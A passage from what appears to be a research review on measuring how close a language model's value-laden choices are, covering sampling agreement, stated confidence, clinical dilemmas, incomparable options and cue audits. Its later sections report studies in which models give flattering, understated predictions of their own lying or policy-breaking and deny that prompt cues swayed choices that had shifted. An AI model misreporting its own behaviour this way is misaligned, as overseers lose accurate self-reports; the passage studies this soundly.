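| Law only | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 |

Del and colleagues found that combining both signals with two samples did better on average than using either signal alone with eight. The combination helps because the signals carry different information when there are few samples. They ranked questions quite differently at that point, and the rankings grew more alike as the number of samples increased. The exact weights made little difference, as long as both signals had some weight.

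Law was an exception. One stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and seven more samples added only 0.02. Legal questions often involve weighing opposing arguments, but that can't fully explain the poor result, because philosophy questions do too and stated confidence reached 0.717 there from one sample. The result in law therefore doesn't by itself imply that stated confidence would do equally poorly on conflicts between values.

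Changing the confidence prompt had a modest effect. Del and colleagues tried six methods. Some asked the model for its confidence along with its answer, and others had it read its own reasoning afterwards and rate it. In mathematics, AUROC ranged from 0.676 to 0.738 across the methods. The worst method in every field had the model look for hedging language in the reasoning.

Other work ranks the signals differently. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark in which errors have different costs, found that stated confidence ordered responses better than a plain decision to answer or refuse in every comparison. In a separate comparison on locally run models, token probabilities improved the ordering, while agreement between samples improved it little or made it worse.

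All these scores concern right answers, and the combined signal can mislead when a choice has no right answer. Suppose the mail agent tells the customer in nine runs and asks the manager in six, and states 90% confidence every time. Agreement is 60% and the average confidence over the nine majority runs is 90%, so the combined signal is 75%, which is further from a tie than agreement alone. The agent may well state high confidence in every run, because each time it has just produced reasons for its choice.

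Kumaran's results suggest that stated confidence partly measures whether a model will stand by an answer. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each saw its own answer and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". When models rated their confidence with verbal labels, the AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for predicting this decision than for predicting correctness. For token probabilities, the typical difference was 0.02. Kumaran found a similar pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models.

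A model can stand by an answer that it might not choose again in another run. The mail agent might write to the customer in about half its runs and ask the manager in the others, yet report high confidence in every run because it stands by whichever choice it made.

A model's internal signals are often more informative than its stated confidence. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence correlated at only 0.09 with the other signals, whereas sampling and internal probes agreed moderately in most cases. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 (4B) on trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.554 for the model's stated confidence, 0.701 for the entropy of its first token, and 0.837 for the best of six probes.

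*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal representations of duty-based and outcome-based ethics disagreed about a scenario. In Mistral-7B, this disagreement had a correlation of 0.36 with the entropy of the model's choices, accounting for about 13% of the variance. The study did not control for other explanations, such as differences in the scenarios' wording.

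### Training a model to report its own consistency

If sampling reveals something that a model's stated confidence leaves out, training might teach the model to state it. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 (4B), which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions before training. For each of 2,000 other questions, Cacioli drew ten answers and set a target confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

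Cacioli had preregistered the plan, including a rule to train only on questions where the most common answer was correct. The rule removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, which under the preregistered plan meant stopping.

In an exploratory second attempt without the rule, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the gain did not come from practice with the format. But accuracy again fell by 7.5 points, and the model's stated confidence was now always either 5% or 95%, about equally often. Its ten answers had been all correct or all wrong on 85% of the training questions, so the training data had few examples in between. Training made the ranking worse on questions of medium difficulty, with four to seven correct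 answers out of ten, which are the questions most like near-ties.

The targets also measured correctness instead of agreement. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its answers agreed perfectly, but its target was 5%. To teach the mail agent to report how settled its choice is, a developer would have to use the choice share as the target and include many close choices.

Reinforcement learning runs into a related obstacle. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe a common reward for a response with stated confidence $c$:

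$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81 points, but this penalty may not teach the model caution, because it learns only from the confidence values it states. Wang and colleagues prove that the learning signal for a value is at most proportional to the probability of stating it. If a model states 50% once in a thousand responses, training barely teaches it to state 50% when that would be accurate. When they trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, calibration error fell, but AUROC didn't improve. The trained model's success rate fell by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

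Their solution adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. Each confidence target is the average of the model's success rate on the problem, measured over 50 responses, and the particular response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, the stage uses equal numbers of examples for each target value. With this stage, calibration and AUROC improved under five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks. Balancing would probably matter even more for value conflicts if most of an agent's choices are settled, because near-ties would be rare in unbalanced training data.

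A developer can also remove a mismatch between what a model says and what it does by changing what it does. Pres and colleagues distinguish training that fits a model's descriptions to its behaviour from training that fits its behaviour to its descriptions. Suppose the mail agent claims that it would always tell the customer but does so in 55% of runs. If a developer trains it to say "55%", it reports the near-tie accurately and its behaviour stays the same. Training it to tell the customer every time makes the original claim true by removing the near-tie.

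Even training a model only to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of each model's own measured behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

### Do models know their own choice shares?

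Few tests directly compare a model's stated confidence with its choices in value conflicts. Such a test would ask a model how often it would pick each side of a particular conflict, or how close the sides were, and compare the answer with how often it picks each side when the same request is sampled repeatedly. Existing studies each cover part of this test.

Mahajan and colleagues compared models' stated values with their choices in dilemmas, but converted both into rankings of 16 values. A model that ranks honesty above deference therefore scores the same whether it chooses honesty 51% or 99% of the time. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) collected confidence ratings on moral dilemmas, and the model gave a number in all 31 responses. But the study drew only one response per prompt, so the ratings can't be compared with how often the model made each choice.

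How often a model reports a tie also depends on the task. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between two patients and found that they almost never expressed indecision, even when the task allowed it. In the tests by Mahajan and colleagues, however, models often gave neutral answers about abstract values. A model's failure to say that either option would do is therefore weak evidence that it clearly prefers one.

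*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) comes closest to asking a model for a choice share. In one of its tasks, a model sees a request and estimates how often its output would have a certain feature if it answered repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code for one problem would call certain built-in functions, but the code called them in one of five samples. Even with only five samples, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 4% to 62%, so the estimate was too high.

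Zeng and colleagues found that, across their whole benchmark, models did better than a simple rule that ignored the particular request, but made systematic mistakes, such as wrongly denying that an edit to the prompt would change their answer. Reinforcement learning improved the average score in three model families. Models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, and in some comparisons Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. The questions covered mathematics, code, safety and social bias, but not choices between two of the model's own values.

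Blandfort and Pawar tested behaviour closer to the mail agent's. They measured how often 12 model configurations did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying or breaking a policy, and asked the models to predict those rates. They correlated the predicted and actual rates across situations.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model predicts itself from a description | 0.04 |
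| Same, with the choice put as a conflict between its stated values | 0.09 |
| Model predicts itself after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model sees the items and predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models see the items and predict themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers reflected more of a general picture of how AI assistants behave than knowledge of their own tendencies. Frontier models were not detectably better. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. For harmful behaviour, models that had only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for an AI agent in general. The mail agent might likewise understate how often it would keep a customer waiting for news of a fault.

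These rates are not quite choice shares. In the test of giving way under pressure, each situation was a whole school or university subject. A model that abandons half its correct answers in chemistry may give way about half the time on every question, or it may always give way on some questions and never on others. A model could accurately predict its choice share on each question and still mispredict the average over a subject it had only seen described. Showing it the exact items removes most of that difficulty, but the correlation still reached only 0.24.

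A direct test could use a hundred emails like the kettle complaint, with many runs of each. The observer would ask for the expected share in a separate session, so that a letter the agent has already written doesn't bias its estimate. The number of runs matters because noise in the measured shares limits how accurate any prediction can appear. If true shares average 50% and vary between emails with a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect self-report would have a correlation of only about 0.81 with shares measured over ten runs. With fifty runs, the limit rises to 0.95. The observer should also ask a different model to predict the mail agent's shares. If that model does just as well, the agent's own report adds nothing beyond what an outsider could guess from the email.

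## Close for the model is not the same as disputed among people

"Contested" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different test. For example, the firm might call a choice contested if the mail agent tells the customer in 55 runs and asks the manager in 45, if the firm's managers disagree about what to do, or if another vendor's agent does the opposite.

| Meaning | What an observer examines | Example from the mail case |
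|---|---|---|
| Near-tie in one model | Repeated runs of one agent | The agent tells the customer in 52 of 100 runs |
| Disagreement among people | Answers from many people | Half of the firm's managers would tell, and half would ask |
| Disagreement among models | The usual choices of several models | One vendor's agent always tells, and another's always asks |
| Incomparable options | The effect of slightly improving one option | Neither action is better, and a slightly shorter wait for the manager does not settle the matter |

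Any of these can occur without the others. The managers might split evenly over a case in which the agent tells the customer every time. Some writers deliberately move between the meanings. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for example, takes an account of options that a single person cannot rank and applies it to conflicts between stakeholders. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, distinguishes the two. Experts could all agree that no single weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct, and the choice would then be hard without being disputed.

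### Fifty clinical dilemmas

The most direct comparison of model uncertainty with human disagreement comes from medicine. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical cases with two defensible recommendations each. In one case, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain, and the parents want life support to continue. The doctor must either keep the baby on the ventilator or remove the tube and provide comfort care. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60, and edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

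Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. For 11 of the 12 models, the median normalised entropy was zero, so each of those models gave the same answer all ten times on more than half of the cases. Among the physicians, the median was 0.855, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split.

On average, model uncertainty was no higher on the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

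The physicians' entropy, however, measures variation between people, while each model's entropy measures variation between runs of that model. Twenty-five doctors could split 18 to 7 even if each would give the same answer every time. To learn whether models are more consistent than individual doctors, someone would have to ask the same doctors repeatedly.

It is fairer to compare the panel with a group of different models, using each model's usual choice in each case. Pairs of models agreed on 60% to 92% of the cases, and pairs of physicians on 38% to 82%. The models disagreed with each other less than the physicians did, but far more than repeated answers from the same model did.

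#### What ten answers can show

Ten runs are enough to rule out a near-tie in most of these cases. The median model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the cases. A model with a 55% chance of choosing one of the two options would do so only about 3% of the time. Ten runs also show that the models were not reproducing the physicians' proportions, because a model that copied a 72–28 split would give ten identical answers less than 4% of the time.

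Ten runs are too few to show how lopsided the settled choices were. A model that would pick the same option 93% of the time in one case and 99.9% of the time in another can have a measured entropy of zero in both, which hides any link between human disagreement and these smaller differences. With only 50 cases, each correlation also has a margin of error of about ±0.28. The results are good evidence against a strong link between how much a model's choices vary across runs and how much the physicians disagreed, but they don't rule out a weak one.

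Chandak and colleagues randomised the order of the options only once, when they built each case, so each model was given the same order in all ten runs. A tendency to favour one label, like the one Buchanan and Foster found, could therefore also make a clinical near-tie look unanimous. Writing out a reasoned answer may weaken this tendency, but reversing the order in half the runs would have tested for it.

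The instruction to choose was not the main cause of the consistency. When the researchers removed it, ten models still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of responses. The median proportion of cases with at least 90% agreement fell only from 80% to 77%.

In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached that level of agreement on 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. The newer model's usual recommendation differed from the older one's on six cases. Even though each version rarely changes its answer to the same case, a patient could get opposite advice from the two.

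#### Rewording and reversing the cases

Consistent answers might also depend on the exact wording. To test this, Chandak and colleagues reworded only the value-laden phrases in each case, such as a patient's stated wish. They changed between 20% and 100% of the words in these phrases, ran each version ten times on three models, and counted how often the answer differed from the majority choice on the original wording.

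The average flip rate stayed below 9% at every level of rewording, against a retest baseline of 3%. A test found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.58), although flips became very slightly more common as more words changed. The test compares ranks, and most flip rates were probably at or near zero, so it could miss an increase confined to a few cases. The researchers also excluded cases where the original runs split evenly, which were the closest choices. So the result is better evidence that rewording rarely changes a settled choice than that it has no effect on a near-tie.

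Reversing what the phrases meant had a much larger effect, raising the average flip rate to 23%. For example, a patient who had wanted one treatment might now want the other. The models kept their original recommendation in the remaining 77% of runs, which may be reasonable in many cases because other considerations can outweigh the one that changed.

The models' explanations covered 86% of the relevant values on average, with both sides counted equally, so someone who read only the explanations might have expected more hesitation. If the mail agent carefully discusses both actions before telling the customer, that is weak evidence that it nearly asked the manager.

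#### Which values the choices favour

VALUEPRISM also estimates how each model weighs four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and fairness (justice). For each case $i$, the researchers fitted

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers that favour the first option, and $w_v$ is the weight of value $v$. The term $\Delta_{i,v}$ measures how much better the first option serves that value, on a scale from −2 to 2. The weights were then converted into percentages.

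The pooled physicians gave autonomy 44% of the weight, Gemini 3 Pro gave it 31% and GPT-5.2 gave it 6%. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the pooled physicians than 95% of the individual physicians were. When other doctors labelled which values each option served, the comparison with the physicians was fairly stable, but the ranking of values within a model was not, and only six of the 12 models kept the same top value.

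The weights, like margins, also depend on noise. When the researchers pool the doctors' data, disagreement between doctors shrinks the weights just as indecision within one doctor would. A panel of doctors with firm but conflicting priorities can therefore look like one doctor with only mild priorities.

### An earlier survey of ambiguous scenarios

Models were not always so consistent on hard cases. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models on 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life. They put each ambiguous scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the options in both orders, and sampled ten answers per form at temperature 1.

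Most models favoured the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, but seven models, most of them large commercial systems, showed a clear preference in most of the ambiguous scenarios too. Their average entropy was about 0.7, equivalent to an 80–20 split. Four of the seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, tended to prefer the same actions as one another. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given these models preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases, but they did not test this.

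Pooling six question forms can make a model look undecided when it merely reacts to the form. The paper's definitions imply that the pooled entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z} H(p_z) + \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z} \text{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

$Z$ is the set of question forms, $p_z$ gives the choice shares under form $z$, and $\bar p$ is their average. The first sum measures uncertainty within each form, and the second measures how far each form's shares are from the average. A model that always picks the option listed first has a pooled share of 50% and an entropy of 1, all of it from the second sum. On the clear scenarios, three small OpenAI models looked uncertain mainly because their answers changed with the form, while some small Google and BigScience models were uncertain within each form.

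The survey did not measure how much people disagreed about the ambiguous scenarios. The researchers wrote 100 of them, used a language model to generate more, and screened the results themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reused the scenarios, says that even in the ambiguous ones, one action is closer to common sense. Its example is a choice between leaving a badly injured deer on the road and killing it to end its pain. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) noted that nobody had yet studied how well models' confidence was calibrated in morally ambiguous scenarios.

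VALUEPRISM supplied a human panel for its cases, and its models were much more consistent than most of those in the 2023 survey. Clear preferences in hard cases may have become normal in newer models, but the two results are not directly comparable because the earlier survey covered everyday moral scenarios and pooled six question forms. Pooling can only raise entropy relative to the average for a single form.

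### Options that cannot be ranked

A choice may also be hard because the two options cannot be ranked, even by someone who knows all the facts. The main argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, presents it as part of a case against the view that two comparable things must be better, worse or equal. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post about her argument, sets it out step by step:

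1. Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo.
2. A slightly improved Mozart would be more creative than the real one.
3. The improved Mozart would still not be more creative than Michelangelo.
4. If the real Mozart and Michelangelo were exactly equal, the improved Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo. He isn't, so they are not equal.

The philosopher Joseph Raz took a failure of this kind as a sign that the options are incomparable. Chang argues that many such options are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her examples include a duty to keep promises that conflicts with a duty to avoid causing unnecessary pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some writers call options incommensurable if no number can express the difference between them, even when one is clearly better.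 Raz uses the term more strictly, for options that also cannot be ranked.

A recognised gap in the argument is that "more creative" is vague, and there may be no definite answer to whether the improved Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against that explanation separately.

Other philosophers argue against incomparability itself. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) starts with two people and two kinds of life, A and B, that supposedly can't be ranked. In one lottery, a coin toss gives both people life A or both people life B. In another, the coin toss decides which person gets A and which gets B. Each person has an even chance of either life in both lotteries.

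Suppose that one person's life A in the first lottery becomes slightly better. That lottery is then better for one person and no worse for the other, so it seems better overall. But if A and B are strongly incomparable, none of its possible results is better than any result of the other lottery. Anyone who accepts this incomparability must either deny that the first lottery is better or accept that a lottery can be better without having any better result.

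#### What a 50% share leaves open

Suppose the manager will take 24 hours to reply, and the mail agent tells the customer in half of its runs and asks the manager in the other half. The observer then shortens the wait to 23 hours, which makes asking slightly better. If the two actions had been exactly equally good, asking should now be the better one. If the agent still splits evenly, that may not be enough to show that it treats the two actions as incomparable.

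But a noisy chooser may also show no visible response to a small improvement. If the agent's decisiveness $s$ is 10 hours, shortening the wait by one hour raises the share of runs in which it asks only from 50% to 52.5%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 6,300 runs of each version, so an unchanged split in a few hundred runs is no evidence against an exact tie.

Larger improvements are more informative. Suppose the agent picks one of two weightings of honesty and deference at random for each run. One favours asking whenever the wait is under 14 hours, and the other whenever it is under 34. Between those limits, the agent asks in 50% of runs, however often the observer shortens the wait by an hour. By contrast, the noisy agent with $s = 10$ would ask 62% of the time at 19 hours, and about 130 runs would usually be enough to distinguish that from 50%.

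Wang proposes a design similar to this two-weighting agent for identifying hard choices. The agent has several reward models with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way of trading off the objectives. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If the models rank the options differently, and slightly improving one option does not make them agree, the agent classifies the choice as hard.

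Even with a full response curve, though, an outside observer may not be able to tell incomparability from noise. Many weightings with smoothly spread switching points can produce exactly the same curve as a single weighting with random noise. A flat stretch in the curve doesn't prove incomparability either, since the agent may ignore small differences in waiting time.

An agent that cannot rank two options because they are incomparable may always take the one listed first, which would give a share of 100% rather than 50%. Wang therefore argues that choice behaviour alone cannot distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty, and that high entropy is not a test for incomparability.

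Asking the agent does not reliably solve this problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who provide preference data for training generally have to pick one option and cannot report that two are incomparable. Adding "incomparable" as an answer would help only if people could distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty, and Wang doubts that most can do so reliably.

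The distinction still matters to the firm. If telling and asking are exactly equal, the firm can let any small advantage decide, such as a manager being free an hour earlier. If they are incomparable, a small advantage is not enough to decide, and the firm has to choose which value its agent should put first.

### Whether answers should mirror human disagreement

Some researchers think a model's answers should vary where people disagree. Under one idea of pluralism, which Chandak and colleagues take from Sorensen and colleagues, a model should reproduce the spread of opinion in a reference population. If physicians split 55–45, the model's answers should split in about the same proportions.

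The strongest practical reason for this distinction is scale. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can see another with different priorities. If a whole health service uses one consistent model, every patient in similar circumstances gets the same recommendation, and the minority view may disappear from practice. Chandak and colleagues warn of this even though most of the models they tested had priorities within the range they saw among physicians.

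Varying recommendations at random is a poor way to advise individual patients, however. Suppose 72% of patients have priorities that favor one option, 28% have priorities that favor the other, and the model can't tell which patients are which. Always recommending the majority option suits 72% of them. Recommending each option in proportion to its support suits only about 60%, because $0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.60$. Two identical patients may also get opposite advice by chance, and one patient could keep asking until they get the answer they prefer. Some patients in the minority would now get advice that suits them, but asking each patient what matters to them would serve both groups better.

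Mirroring human disagreement also requires choosing whom to mirror. The VALUEPRISM panel consisted of unpaid volunteers recruited mainly through American academic medical centres, and patients or doctors elsewhere may divide differently. Some disagreement comes from mistakes or missing information, and there is no reason for a model to copy that disagreement.

A model would also need to know where people disagree, and simulating individuals may not be a good way to find out. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict when four people would differ over which values lay behind an argument. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that are found. Predicting each person's labels and then comparing them scored at most 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. A model trained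 directly to predict disagreement scored 0.80.

To represent disagreement without randomising its advice, a model can explain both options and report that physicians disagree about them, or adapt its recommendation to the patient's stated priorities. A health service could also consult several models with different priorities, although someone would still have to decide which models to include and how to combine their answers. These approaches seem better than a random draw for advising one patient. Varying the answers makes more sense when the purpose is to simulate a population, as in a survey.

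Training a model to mirror people would also change what its choice share means. An auditor who found a 72–28 split could no longer assume it came from the model's own balance of values, because the developer might have trained the model to match a panel's vote.

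## Whether the signals predict when a choice will change

Nobody can mark the mail agent's choice between telling and asking as right or wrong, but an observer can use the signals to make a forecast and see whether it comes true. The usual forecast is that a choice that looks close will be easy to change. It rests on a short argument:

1. A choice with a small margin needs only a small push to change.
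2. Sampling disagreement, flip rates and stated confidence track the margin.
3. So a choice that looks close by these signals is easy to tip.

The argument also assumes that a given cue pushes every choice about equally hard and in the direction its author intended. Experiments cast more doubt on these unstated assumptions than on the arithmetic.

### What a push of fixed size does

On the log-odds scale, the push needed to bring a choice to an even split is by definition equal to its margin, so a push of one unit has very different effects depending on the starting share.

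| Share before | After one unit in favour | After one unit against |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 75% | 89% | 52% |
| 90% | 96% | 77% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97% |

For a small push $d$, the change in a share $p$ is roughly

$$p(1-p)\,d$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at an even split, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A cue that shifts every choice by the same amount in log-odds therefore moves near-ties by more percentage points. To show that near-ties are more sensitive to the cue, an experiment would have to find that they also shift more in log-odds. A 15-point change from 50% to 65% is a shift of 0.62 in log-odds, while one from 90% to 75% is a shift of 1.10.

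Percentage points are still the right unit for the firm, which cares how many customers get a different reply, but log-odds are better for finding out why some replies change more than others.

Counting flips can reverse the ranking, making a settled choice look more sensitive to a cue than a tied one. Suppose an observer runs each request once without the cue and once with it. At an exact tie, the two runs differ half the time whatever the cue does, so the flip rate stays at 50% even if the cue pushes one option's share from 50% to 73%. When an option starts with a 90% share, a cue that lowers it to 77% raises the flip rate from 18% to 29%.

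A near-tied choice can also change without any pressure, because of small numerical differences between processors. To exclude such cases, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) analysed only questions on which the chosen answer led the next one by at least 10 percentage points, both before and after the persuasion attempt.

A study with few runs per question will find significant effects mainly in near-ties, even if the cue pushes equally on every question, because the same push is easier to detect there. At an even split, reliably detecting a push of one unit takes about 70 runs with the cue and 70 without it. At a 90% share, it takes about 125 runs of each kind if the push lowers the share and 275 if it raises it.

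### Matched cues for each option

The most detailed measurements of how cues move moral choices come from Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They put each question to a model without a cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with a matching cue favouring option B. They did this on three benchmarks:

- In a triage task, the model chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in age, wealth, gender, handedness or nationality, and each had between 1 and 10 members.
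- BBQ, a test of social bias, describes an ambiguous scene with two people and asks, for example, which of them was forgetful. The researchers removed the answer "unknown".
- DailyDilemmas contains everyday conflicts, such as whether an injured footballer should play in a decisive match. Here the cue named a value, such as courage, instead of an option.

The five models were Llama 3.3 (70B), GPT-5.2, Qwen3 (235B), DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning. There were seven kinds of cue. Some were a single sentence, such as a user's stated preference, a survey result, vague hearsay or a claim about what a helpful assistant would do. The longest was a set of three worked examples that all favoured the same side.

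To compare the two directions, Blandfort and colleagues measured how far a cue towards option $d$ moved the log-odds of choosing $d$:

$$s(d) = \ln\frac{r_d}{r_0}$$

Here $r_0$ is the odds of choosing $d$ without a cue and $r_d$ is the odds with one. In the worked example, a model saves the young 60% of the time without a cue, 80% when the cue favours the young and 55% when it favours the old. The cue for the young shifts the log-odds by 0.98, and the cue for the old shifts them by 0.20. The asymmetry is the difference between these two shifts.

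They calculated these quantities separately for each condition, a combination of one model, one topic (such as rich against poor) and one kind of cue. They called a condition neutral if its share without a cue was statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

| Benchmark | Average shift with a cue | Average drift on a rerun without one | Neutral conditions with significant asymmetry | Significant effects in the wrong direction |
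|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 44.4% | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 8.8% | 0.2% |

The shifts were 5 to 14 times the drift, so repetition alone can't explain them. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose the older person 47% of the time in BBQ questions about good behaviour. Adding one sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would do lowered that to 2% or raised it to 95%, depending on whom the sentence favoured. Each change is a push of more than three units, which would be enough to reverse a choice with a 95% share.

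In about 40% of the apparently neutral conditions in triage and BBQ, the choice was easier to change in one direction than the other. The BBQ figure is less certain because it rests on only 28 conditions. Correcting for the number of tests lowers it to 28.6% but barely changes the triage figure.

DailyDilemmas is the closest of the three to the mail case, and it provides little evidence of hidden asymmetry. The researchers found 13 asymmetric conditions among the 147 neutral ones at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about 7. Only 3.4% of the 147 remained significant after the correction. The researchers suggest that neutrality is harder to define when each option serves a different value. Telling the customer and asking the manager also serve different values.

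The strength of the original preference predicted the asymmetry poorly, explaining at most 17% of the variation in its size across 1,498 conditions on all three benchmarks. Models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them in BBQ (r = −0.37) but easier to push further the same way in triage (r = 0.26). An observer who knows only that the mail agent tells 60% of customers therefore has little basis for predicting whether a cue for telling would work better than one for asking.

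#### An even split that contains no near-ties

These results are weaker evidence about near-ties than they seem, because each condition pools many comparisons. In triage, the models chose the larger group 97% of the time with reasoning and 82% without it. The researchers made each group the larger one equally often. A model that always saves more lives would therefore save the young half the time overall, even though none of its individual choices was close.

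A push changes the overall share much less in such a mixture. Suppose a model picks the young 99% of the time in half of the comparisons and 1% of the time in the other half. Its overall share is 50%, and a push of one unit towards the young raises it only to 51%. If every comparison were a tie, the same push would raise it to 73%.

Blandfort and colleagues' neutral conditions may thus contain mostly settled choices, mostly near-ties or some of each. To learn which choices moved, one would have to sort individual comparisons by their share before the cue, which would be difficult because the researchers ran each comparison only eight times. An auditor who pools many different emails to the mail agent would face the same problem, and so needs to measure the margin for each email separately.

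#### Cues that backfire

Some cues moved choices away from the recommended option. Most of these backfires came from a few models. Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant effects in triage and 73% in BBQ were backfires, whereas DeepSeek's almost never were. Surveys and hearsay backfired more often than worked examples.

Two opposite cues moved GPT-5.2's choices in the same direction. Without a cue, it saved the young in 57% of triage comparisons. When the user preferred to save the young, that rate rose to between 79% and 94%, depending on the phrasing. When the user preferred to save the old, the rate of saving the young also rose, to between 63% and 78%. Both increases appeared in all eleven phrasings. Someone who knew only that the choice was fairly close would have wrongly predicted the effect of a preference for saving the old.

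A cue can also reverse a lopsided choice. In a small pilot on visa processing, GPT-5.2 gave priority to applicants linked to a Christian parish 89% of the time. When told that the office had typically put those applicants first, it did so only 11% of the time. The cue was meant to reinforce the choice but shifted it 4.2 units in the opposite direction, roughly twice the original margin. In traces from the triage task, models that argued against a cue often appealed to fairness or the danger of discrimination, which suggests one reason for such reversals.

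Reasoning changed which cues influenced the models' choices. In triage, it reduced the effect of social pressure, such as a user's wishes, by an average of 65%. In both triage and BBQ, it more than tripled the effect of worked examples, apparently because models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. The mail agent's most easily changed choices could therefore be quite different if the customer supplied examples of past replies instead of an emotional plea.

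The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of the 5,200 trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue and denied that it had affected the choice. All but 100 of the 5,200 trials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek, by contrast, acknowledged an effect in 92 of its 100 trials.

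However, a denial may be true in any particular trial. When GPT-5.2's share for the young rose from 57% to 70%, the cue may have changed the outcome in as few as 13 runs out of 100, and the model could have correctly denied the effect in the other 87. The 78% figure shows that a model's own account doesn't reveal that a cue has shifted its choices overall, but it doesn't show how many individual denials were wrong. Running the email without the customer's closing line is a better test of whether that line swayed the mail agent than asking the agent.

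### From disagreement to yielding

Unlike the audit with matched cues, *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement between samples predicts which answers will change. The researchers sampled seven models' answers to factual multiple-choice questions, 100 times each for six models and 50 times for GPT-5.4. In a separate conversation, after the model had picked one of four options, they suggested a fifth, incorrect option and asked whether it would switch.

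| Subject | Switched when all samples had agreed | Switched when samples had differed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

On average, models switched to the new option more often on questions that had divided their samples. Ordinary variation among the first four options can't explain this result, because only switches to the new option counted.

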